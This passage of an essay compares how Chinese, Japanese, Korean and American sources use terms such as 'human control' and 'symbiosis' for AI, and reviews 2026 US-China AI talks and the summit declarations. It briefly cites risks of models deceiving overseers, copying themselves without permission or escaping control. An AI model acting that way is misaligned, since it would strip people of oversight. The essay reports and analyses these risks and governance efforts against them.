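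The Chinese wording supports the same conclusion. In China's state radio report on the summit (2026), *中美成果共识丰富双边关系内涵 提振国际社会信心* ("China-US consensus enriches bilateral ties and boosts international confidence"), the political scientist Diao Daming of Renmin University said that both countries were able and obliged to *guankong* (管控) the pace and direction of AI. The word combines "manage" and "control". In the same report he used it for how China and the United States should handle their differences, where it cannot mean switching something off.

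Diao added that AI should be *shoukong yu ren, fuwu yu min*, "controlled by people, serving the people". Here *ren* means human beings, while *min* means the people as a political body, as in Mao's slogan "serve the people". China Economic Net (2026), in *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* ("Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of AI worldwide"), used nearly the same formula with *ren* in both places. Its commentary also called for systems to be *anquan kekong*, "safe and controllable", but the risks it listed were false information, leaks of private data, algorithmic discrimination and malicious misuse, and did not include a machine escaping its operators.

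English speakers use "control" in more than one way too. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. He meant the power to correct or stop a machine. That same autumn, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, used the word to mean international regulation when he rejected "a globalist scheme of control" for AI. Translating "control" as *guankong* in both statements could make it seem that Americans disagree about whether machines should obey people.

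The different uses of "human control" hide a disagreement about who would be in charge. The term might mean that a user can stop an agent, that a company can withdraw a model, or that a state can halt a project. Safety researchers can usually ignore the difference when they discuss a superintelligence that nobody can stop, but it matters a great deal for today's systems. For example, downloading an open model gives a Chinese user more control over it and leaves the Chinese state with less.

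"Human-centred" is even vaguer. Japan's 2019 principles use the term *ningen chūshin* (人間中心), and Korea's 2020 national AI ethics standards use similar language. Both documents are voluntary. The EU's AI Act also promotes "human-centric" AI, but it requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and companies that break the law can face heavy fines.

The usual Chinese phrase is *yi ren wei ben* (以人为本), "taking people as the root". It comes from the *Guanzi*, an ancient work on statecraft, which advises a ruler that the state is secure when the root is in good order. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, made it a party slogan. In this tradition the ruler has a duty to look after the people, but that doesn't give an individual the right to overrule the ruler. Xi used the phrase at the White House together with *xiangshang xiangshan*, roughly "uplifting and good", according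 to Sputnik's Chinese service (2026) in *白宮：中美兩國元首同意將相關新興技術稱為“超級智能”，而非“人工智能”* ("White House: Chinese and US leaders agree to call the technology 'super intelligence'"). Chinese officials often use the second phrase to describe the internet culture they want.

Zeng considers the human-centred approach too narrow. He objects to people treating everything else as a means to their own ends, but an English reader might wrongly conclude that he cares less about people than the Japanese government does.

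A diplomatic text that used neither term would have to specify who can stop a system, who can complain about it and what happens to a developer who ignores them. Governments disagree on all three, which is presumably one reason they like the terms.

### One pair of characters in three languages

The Japanese word *kyōsei* (共生) combines the characters for "together" and "live". Japanese botanists used it in the late nineteenth century to translate the biological term "symbiosis", and in the 1920s the Buddhist priest Shiio Benkyō led a movement with the same characters in its name. Ministries now use *tabunka kyōsei*, "multicultural *kyōsei*", for policies on foreign residents, and Japan's 2023 law on dementia has "*kyōsei* society" in its title. An official who hears of *kyōsei* with AI may therefore think of including a group that others might shut out. In such cases the majority usually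 has to make room, and nobody expects the newcomers to take over.

In China, the best-known official use of *gongsheng* concerns the environment. The Communist Party lists the "harmonious *gongsheng* of humanity and nature" among the features of Chinese modernisation. This fits Zeng's symbiotic society, which includes animals and plants. But the state alone decides how to protect a forest, so an official who used the same word for AI could mean something much closer to Xi's "trusted tool" than to negotiation with a superintelligence.

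Koreans learn *gongsaeng* (공생), "symbiosis", in biology lessons. Politicians generally prefer *sangsaeng* (상생), "mutual life", for partnerships that benefit both sides, such as those between large and small companies. *Gongsaeng* can also have a negative sense, as when a newspaper uses it to describe politicians and businesses that feed off each other.

The American computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider used the English word "symbiosis" in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) for a partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work. He thought machines might eventually do the thinking alone and saw symbiosis as the period before that, whereas Yamakawa thinks symbiosis matters most afterward.

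So people who use the same word may disagree about almost everything that matters for safety. Licklider would have said that people could still switch the machine off, Zeng would say they can for now, and Yamakawa would say they probably can't.

English-language readers are most likely to see surrender in the phrase "equal coexistence", because they tend to read it as a claim about power. On that reading, people would give up the right to overrule a machine and would have no protection left if it were far stronger than them. But the usual Japanese word for "equal" in such contexts, *taitō* (対等), often refers to standing. Two companies of very different sizes can announce a *taitō* merger, even though everybody may know which one will run the merged company. On this reading, equal coexistence means that each side should treat the other with respect. That is less alarming but no safer, since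 people couldn't force a far stronger machine to respect them.

"Evolving human values" causes a similar problem, because it can remind English-language readers of a machine that makes people easier to satisfy by changing what they want. But human values have also changed for good reasons, as when people came to condemn slavery. Yudkowsky himself proposed in 2004 that a superintelligence should act on what people would want if they knew more and had grown further together. He too expected values to develop, though by standards that people already hold. Zeng's wish that people would care more about ants might meet those standards.

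Some disagreement remains after these corrections. Zeng would let a superintelligence help decide what the new values are, while Yudkowsky would have it work out what people's own values imply. The word "surrender" is unfair to Zeng as long as people keep the final decision. It is more accurate for Yamakawa's circle, which plans a handover to AI. Yamakawa could answer that people can't surrender control they are going to lose anyway. The dispute would then be about his forecast rather than his vocabulary.

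### "Super Intelligence"

One unusual translation problem came from Washington. After Xi's visit in September 2026, the White House announced that he and President Trump had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes the American announcement of the talks. CCTV, the Chinese state broadcaster, published China's list of results in *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) ("China and the US reach eight points of consensus").

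| | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | *Rengong zhineng* (人工智能), "artificial intelligence" |
| Talks | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of SI | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November |
| Emergencies | A channel for SI incidents | A channel for AI incidents |
| Agreement on the name | Both leaders agreed to use the new term | Not mentioned |

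The English version from China's state news agency, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), also said "artificial intelligence" throughout. When a reporter asked about the difference, China's foreign ministry replied that China valued the American position and respected the American *tifa* (提法), or wording (*外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*, "Foreign ministry spokesperson answers a question on AI", 2026). Chinese officials choose their own *tifa* with care, and this reply avoided a dispute without committing China to the American term. The ministry also said that all sides could discuss the matter and "seek consensus", which suggests that the leaders hadn't settled on a term. It didn't deny that Xi had agreed, so what he said in private is unclear. But on 16 November its spokeswoman Mao Ning was still saying *rengong zhineng*, according to China News Service (2026).

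On 29 September, Trump made the term official at home with an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. But the order gave the new term the same definition that AI already has in American law, as Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. A program that only suggests films therefore counts as a super intelligence. Kratsios had 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress.

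In English, careful writers can still distinguish the two meanings, since the order uses two capitalised words and researchers usually write one lowercase word. Chinese has neither capitals nor spaces between words. Sputnik's Chinese service translated the White House's term as *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能), which Chinese writers also use for superintelligence in Bostrom's and Zeng's sense. If Chinese officials adopted the label, they would seem to be announcing talks about a machine that surpasses people in almost everything.

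Americans have not settled on the term either. Giella found both "SI" and "AI" on the same federal web pages, and California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Congressman Ted Lieu would use "SI" only for models that are near or past true superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and under the order's definition that ban would also cover film recommendations and spam filters.

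The dispute over the label is only about wording, because both governments mean the same technology. The lack of a shared definition of "incident" is more serious. Stan noted that the White House hadn't defined the term, and the Chinese list doesn't define it either. Both governments would probably expect a call about a model that broke out of its test environment and attacked a power grid. But if an American chatbot told millions of Chinese users about a banned subject, Beijing could regard this as an *anquan* incident, while Washington might regard it as normal chatbot use.

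## What the differences do to international cooperation

The undefined word "incident" raises the wider question of whether governments have to agree on what AI safety is before they can work on it together.

Some people think these differences make cooperation harder, because a promise is worth little if each side means something different by it. A government that agreed to help China with AI *anquan* might find it had agreed to help with censorship. Colville doubted the Chinese companies' 2024 pledge for a similar reason.

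Others think rivals need only a shared interest and a narrow task to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, although they disagreed about most other things. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, applies this reasoning to AI. It considers whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal secrets or give a rival a chance to do harm, and concludes that work on shared protocols and on ways to verify what others are doing with AI is suitable.

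### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China sent a vice minister of science and technology and signed the *Bletchley Declaration* with the EU and 27 other countries, including Japan, Korea and the United States. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a source of substantial risk. Japan, China and Korea therefore accepted the central worry of the English-language debate in the terms used in that debate.

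The declaration was easy to sign because it didn't require anybody to test a model or report an accident. On the second day, a smaller group of governments discussed with leading companies how to test models before release. Japan and Korea took part, but China did not.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, hosted by Korea and Britain, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Declaration* for "safe, innovative and inclusive" AI. The title puts safety beside two aims the Korean government cares about at least as much. China wasn't part of the leaders' session. It joined the ministers' meeting the next day but did not sign their statement, which was more specific than anything agreed at Bletchley. In that statement, 27 countries and the EU recognised that models might evade human oversight through manipulation and deception, or copy themselves without permission. Korea's safety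 institute now lists almost the same dangers among the risks that need national attention.

One Chinese company, Zhipu, went further than its government. It joined Naver, Samsung and 13 other companies in promising to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The promise was voluntary, and each company could set its own level.

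How specific a text is doesn't fully explain whether China and other countries will sign it. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, China, Japan and Korea all signed the closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and Britain refused. American officials feared too much regulation, and British officials wanted more on national security. The United States had changed presidents in the 15 months since Bletchley, which probably explains its refusal better than culture does.

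When Korea hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders in 2025, it again brought China and the United States to agree on a joint text. All the members adopted an AI initiative that runs to 2030 and deals mainly with innovation, skills and infrastructure. Countries hardly need a shared idea of safety to cooperate on these subjects.

### A network without China

The Seoul summit also produced a plan for the national AI safety institutes to work together. Their network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with nine countries and the EU as members. Japan and Korea have belonged from the start. China is not a member, although its AI Safety and Development Association presents itself to foreigners as China's counterpart to these institutes.

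Alliances explain the network's membership better than ideas about AI do. Japan is a member, although some of its researchers want to prepare for a handover of power to machines. China's president wants AI to remain a tool under human control, which is much closer to what member governments say, but China does not belong to the network.

In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain, which coordinates it, had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States had renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The word "safety" was gone from all three names, but the members continued their joint testing. This is fairly good evidence for the narrow view that specialists who agree on what to measure can keep working while politicians argue about what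 to call it.

The institutes still run into language differences. In one joint exercise, they tested two open models in ten languages, including Japanese, Korean, Mandarin and Cantonese. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. An AI judge and human reviewers assessed the answers. The models' safeguards and the AI judge's reliability both varied with the language and the type of harm. The testers concluded that literal translation was not enough. For instance, a question about a crime may need to mention a local law or use local slang to test the same thing in another language, though engineers can fix differences in meaning of this kind.

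The exercise included Mandarin, although no Chinese institute helped with it. The members can also download China's open models and test them without asking permission. The American centre tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It measured their skills, their security and how often they repeated what it called inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives, and found that they did so four times as often as the American models in the comparison. Official testers in both China and the United States therefore look at political content, though the Chinese regulator would presumably mark many of the same answers as correct.

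Testing from outside doesn't show what a developer saw during training, whether its engineers have had an accident, or what an unreleased model can do. The network would need Chinese cooperation to learn these things.

### The scientists' red lines

Scientists from China and the West have been meeting separately since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The conveners are Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines. In paraphrase:

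- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.
- None should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- None should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction or to violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- None should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
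- None should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could cross the other four lines.

The list does not depend on whether one sees AI as a tool, a partner or a future member of society. It also contains no political content, although some of the Chinese participants advise a government that strictly regulates such content. Evidently, either the scientists did not need a shared idea of safety to agree on it, or they already had enough of one.

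The lines are harder to apply than to agree on. AI systems now do a good deal of the work of improving AI, usually because a company has asked them to. A developer would say that such a request counts as explicit human approval, but somebody who drew the line to keep people in charge of the pace might disagree. The fourth line concerns what a system can do, whatever its owner intends. According to TC260, models have completed attack simulations unaided. These simulations caused no financial loss, but they come uncomfortably close to the line.

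Parts of the list reappear in later policy. Two months after the Beijing meeting, the ministers in Seoul named unauthorised copying and deception as severe risks. TC260 included AI that copies itself and gathers resources in its first framework that September, and Shanghai AI Lab tests models against red lines of its own. It's unclear how much of this the dialogues caused, because the same ideas were circulating in published research and several participants were also advising governments. The dialogues probably made it easier for Chinese officials to treat such risks as an ordinary scientific concern rather than an American one.

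But no government has turned the five red lines into an international rule. When the scientists met in Shanghai in July 2025, they were still asking for red lines that countries could verify. That September, more than 200 public figures called for an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. The American and Chinese governments held a summit a year later, and the AI passages in the texts they published afterward contain no red lines.

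### China's own route

China has meanwhile tried to build international institutions that it doesn't need an invitation to join. In October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative that called for AI to remain under human control. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai.

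Safety governance is the tenth point in the plan. Earlier points cover topics such as innovation, digital infrastructure, data and the use of AI in industry, and a later one covers helping poorer countries build their own abilities. This order reflects the interests of many governments whose countries have no advanced AI developer. They may fear that rich countries will keep the technology to themselves in the name of safety, and China offers them access and a vote.

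By September 2026 the organisation existed, and journalists and officials in Beijing had to reconcile it with the new talks between China and the United States. At a foreign ministry briefing on 28 September, Sputnik's Chinese service reported, a foreign reporter asked whether China had changed its position. The reporter said that China had long favoured a broad multilateral approach, including ethical guidelines and human control, that the Americans preferred something limited to safety and to warnings between particular parties, and that the new arrangement looked more like the American idea.

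The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly, but said China wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. According to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), he also described the talks with Washington as integral to a constructive relationship between the two countries. China wants to use both channels, and can pursue a general idea of good governance at the UN while working on a few narrow tasks with its main rival.

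Members of the large organisation could help with safety by agreeing on common tests for the models they buy, and a ministry that cannot afford a testing laboratory could rely on someone else's results. But the members could not decide when a company in California should stop a training run. For the risks that worry Bengio and Christiano, the organisation matters mainly if it influences Chinese developers or if countries with developers of their own accept its standards.

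Japan and Korea have to consider their alliances with the United States when they choose between such groups. In December 2025 both signed Pax Silica, an American declaration on supply chains for AI and chips. The United States signed another AI supply-chain agreement with nine countries shortly before the Shenzhen summit of November 2026. When asked about that agreement, Mao Ning of China's foreign ministry called AI the common property of humanity and objected to drawing ideological lines and to "closed and exclusive small circles", in a translation of the remarks that China News Service published. Dozens of countries have joined Japan's Hiroshima AI Process because it requires little of them.

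### The United States and China in 2026

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. There was no second round under President Biden, but that November he and Xi made a narrow commitment to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, which didn't require either side to explain what it thought AI was for.

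Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start new AI safety talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the talks in New York in September, CCTV reported. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling this the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations.

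Trade talks between the US and China are an odd place to discuss AI. They have senior leaders and take place regularly, so somebody is likely to notice if AI drops off the agenda, but negotiators who also deal with tariffs may come to treat safety measures as bargaining chips. The two countries agreed to keep talking about AI and discussed a system for notifying each other of incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported that experts saw room for cooperation, particularly on cybersecurity and crisis management, despite the mistrust and American accusations that China steals AI technology.

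Four days later the two presidents met in Washington and, for the first time, jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. They described their aims differently. Xi called for human control of AI, while Trump had just written on social media that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took Trump's post as a sign that he still opposed guardrails.

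They still agreed on an incident channel and a further round of talks in November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likened the channel to a nuclear hotline. OpenAI had asked governments that same week to set up similar secure channels for sharing threats and vulnerabilities. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found no major breakthroughs in the summit as a whole. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms might help the relationship stay stable for longer.

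#### Why a side might not use the channel

Both sides of a nuclear hotline know what a missile is, but the United States and China have no equally clear shared understanding of what an AI channel should report. The channel also requires each country to share bad news about its own companies. Suppose each incident report does 2 units of harm to the sender, through lost secrets and embarrassment, and spares the other country 10 units of damage. If each country reports one incident a year, each gains 8 units overall. But if American companies, which have more of the most advanced models, had six incidents for every Chinese one, the United States would lose 12 units and be spared only 10, so it would be better off without the channel.

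A country has more reason to warn its neighbour of an incident if the incident also threatens the country where it began, and if the neighbour can help to contain it. This would be true of a model that had copied itself onto servers in both countries. The channel is therefore most likely to work for the accidents that the scientists' first red line was meant to prevent, and least likely to work for a theft or a covert attack. Even then, officials need to know which events justify a call. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the two governments' public statements also left open who would staff the channel and what should follow an alert.

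#### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to prevent misunderstanding between the two systems and warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters the same day that the two sides had heard each other's perspectives in technical-level conversations, but that there was nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)).

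Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi repeated that AI must always remain under human control and called for closer coordination against its risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent described a more definite result, counting an understanding on military AI among the trip's major achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

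He described it in three ways, though. He said first that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and finally that neither side should launch a major operation without a person being involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing its route. The last might leave out a drone choosing a target, if the operation was small or a person had already launched it. None of the versions makes clear what the person has to do. An officer who approves 200 targets an hour on a machine's advice is involved but has little control over the decisions. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention the military understanding, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted over a week later that neither side had explained how it would work.

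It is unclear whether the round of talks due in November took place. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's remarks afterwards mention it. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the technical conversations that Rubio described may have counted as the round. No result had become public. The presidents' next meeting was due in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

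The different tasks on the agenda require different amounts of agreement:

| Task | What the two sides would have to define | Position after Shenzhen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exchange testing methods | Which abilities and behaviours to measure | Bessent expected this; no published result |
| Warn each other of incidents | Which events justify a call, and who answers | Agreed in September; no public definition |
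| Keep people in military decisions | Which actions are "major", and what a person must do | Described by Bessent; no public explanation |
| Limit what developers may build | When a model is too dangerous, and how to check | Xi wants human control; Trump opposes new limits |

Engineers could settle the first row of the table among themselves, as the network's members have done. The last row would require each government to stop its own companies because of a judgement about danger, so governments would need something close to a shared idea of safety. The narrow view of cooperation therefore fits what has been achieved so far, while the view that cooperation needs shared ideas explains why it may stop short of the measures that Christiano or Yudkowsky would consider adequate.

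### What the sceptics doubt

Many Chinese participants in this debate would start with US chip restrictions. On the Monday before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent then said that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, while announcing a slowdown for the sake of safety, warned that Chinese companies might pull ahead and create a national security risk. All this makes it hard for people in Beijing to tell whether Americans want to make AI safer or to limit China's share of it.

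The former American officials in Chow's report gave Chinese negotiators another reason for caution. They recommended the talks partly because Washington would learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That may have been a good way to persuade American sceptics, but a Chinese official who reads it will be more reluctant to describe a weakness.

Other Chinese specialists rank the dangers differently. The state think tank CAICT put loss of control below harms that already exist, and China's binding rules for chatbots deal with content first. A specialist with these priorities might agree to the American agenda out of politeness but assign few people to it, and might also want the channel to cover foreign chatbots that spread false reports during a riot. The United States would probably refuse, because the same category could include accurate reports that embarrass the party.

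American sceptics doubt that China means what it says about AI. Rubio said that the Chinese system would always act in its own best interest, and that he expected the same of his own government. The sceptics' doubt has some basis, because China has called for human control of AI since 2023 but has not passed a law that lets it stop a dangerous project.

But motives matter less for some promises than for others. Even a government that cared only about its own survival would not want an AI it couldn't switch off, and the Communist Party cares a great deal about staying in charge. China's interest in avoiding loss of control is therefore believable, even if its talk of humanity's common good is not. Doubts about motives matter more for promises that one side could gain from breaking in secret, such as a limit on training, where the side that cheated might end up with the stronger model. Neither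 trust nor a common philosophy would be enough to support such a limit without inspections, so Bucknall and colleagues' interest in verification is sensible.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also proclaimed AI's value for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult. Trump had stressed that competition earlier in September, saying, "Whoever wins with AI wins." Two countries with identical philosophies could face the same obstacle, because it comes from competition and not from ideas about symbiosis or harmony.

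### Whether symbiosis has entered an international text

None of the main texts discussed here contains the idea that people and AI should adjust to each other. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations and the Hiroshima process documents all refer to human-centric AI. The scientists who met in Shanghai in 2025 put both "alignment" and "human control" in the title of their statement. Xi has asked how people should get along with thinking machines, but at summits he uses the phrase "human control".

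Advocates of symbiosis have had access to international bodies. Zeng Yi, for example, sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, but co-alignment is not among the seven recommendations in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Those include a scientific panel, a regular dialogue between governments and a fund for poorer countries. Zeng had also been one of the 24 experts who drafted UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which all UNESCO members adopted, including Japan, China and Korea.

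That recommendation comes closest to Zeng's language. One of its values is that AI should not threaten the coexistence of humans, other living beings and the natural environment. Zeng's symbiotic society also includes animals and plants, so this value may reflect his thinking, although environmentalists in any country could have written it. AI appears in the sentence only as a possible threat to that coexistence, not as a party to it.

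Governments can agree on "human control" more easily than on symbiosis with AI because it commits them to little and each can assume that it will be the one in control. Symbiosis would raise the question of what AI is owed, on which even Anthropic and Microsoft disagree. The UNESCO recommendation addresses this question briefly, advising governments that responsibility must always lie with people or organisations and that AI systems should not have legal personality. The recommendation isn't binding, but Yamakawa's treaty between humans and AIs would probably require all three countries to abandon it, since an AI without legal personality could not sign the treaty.
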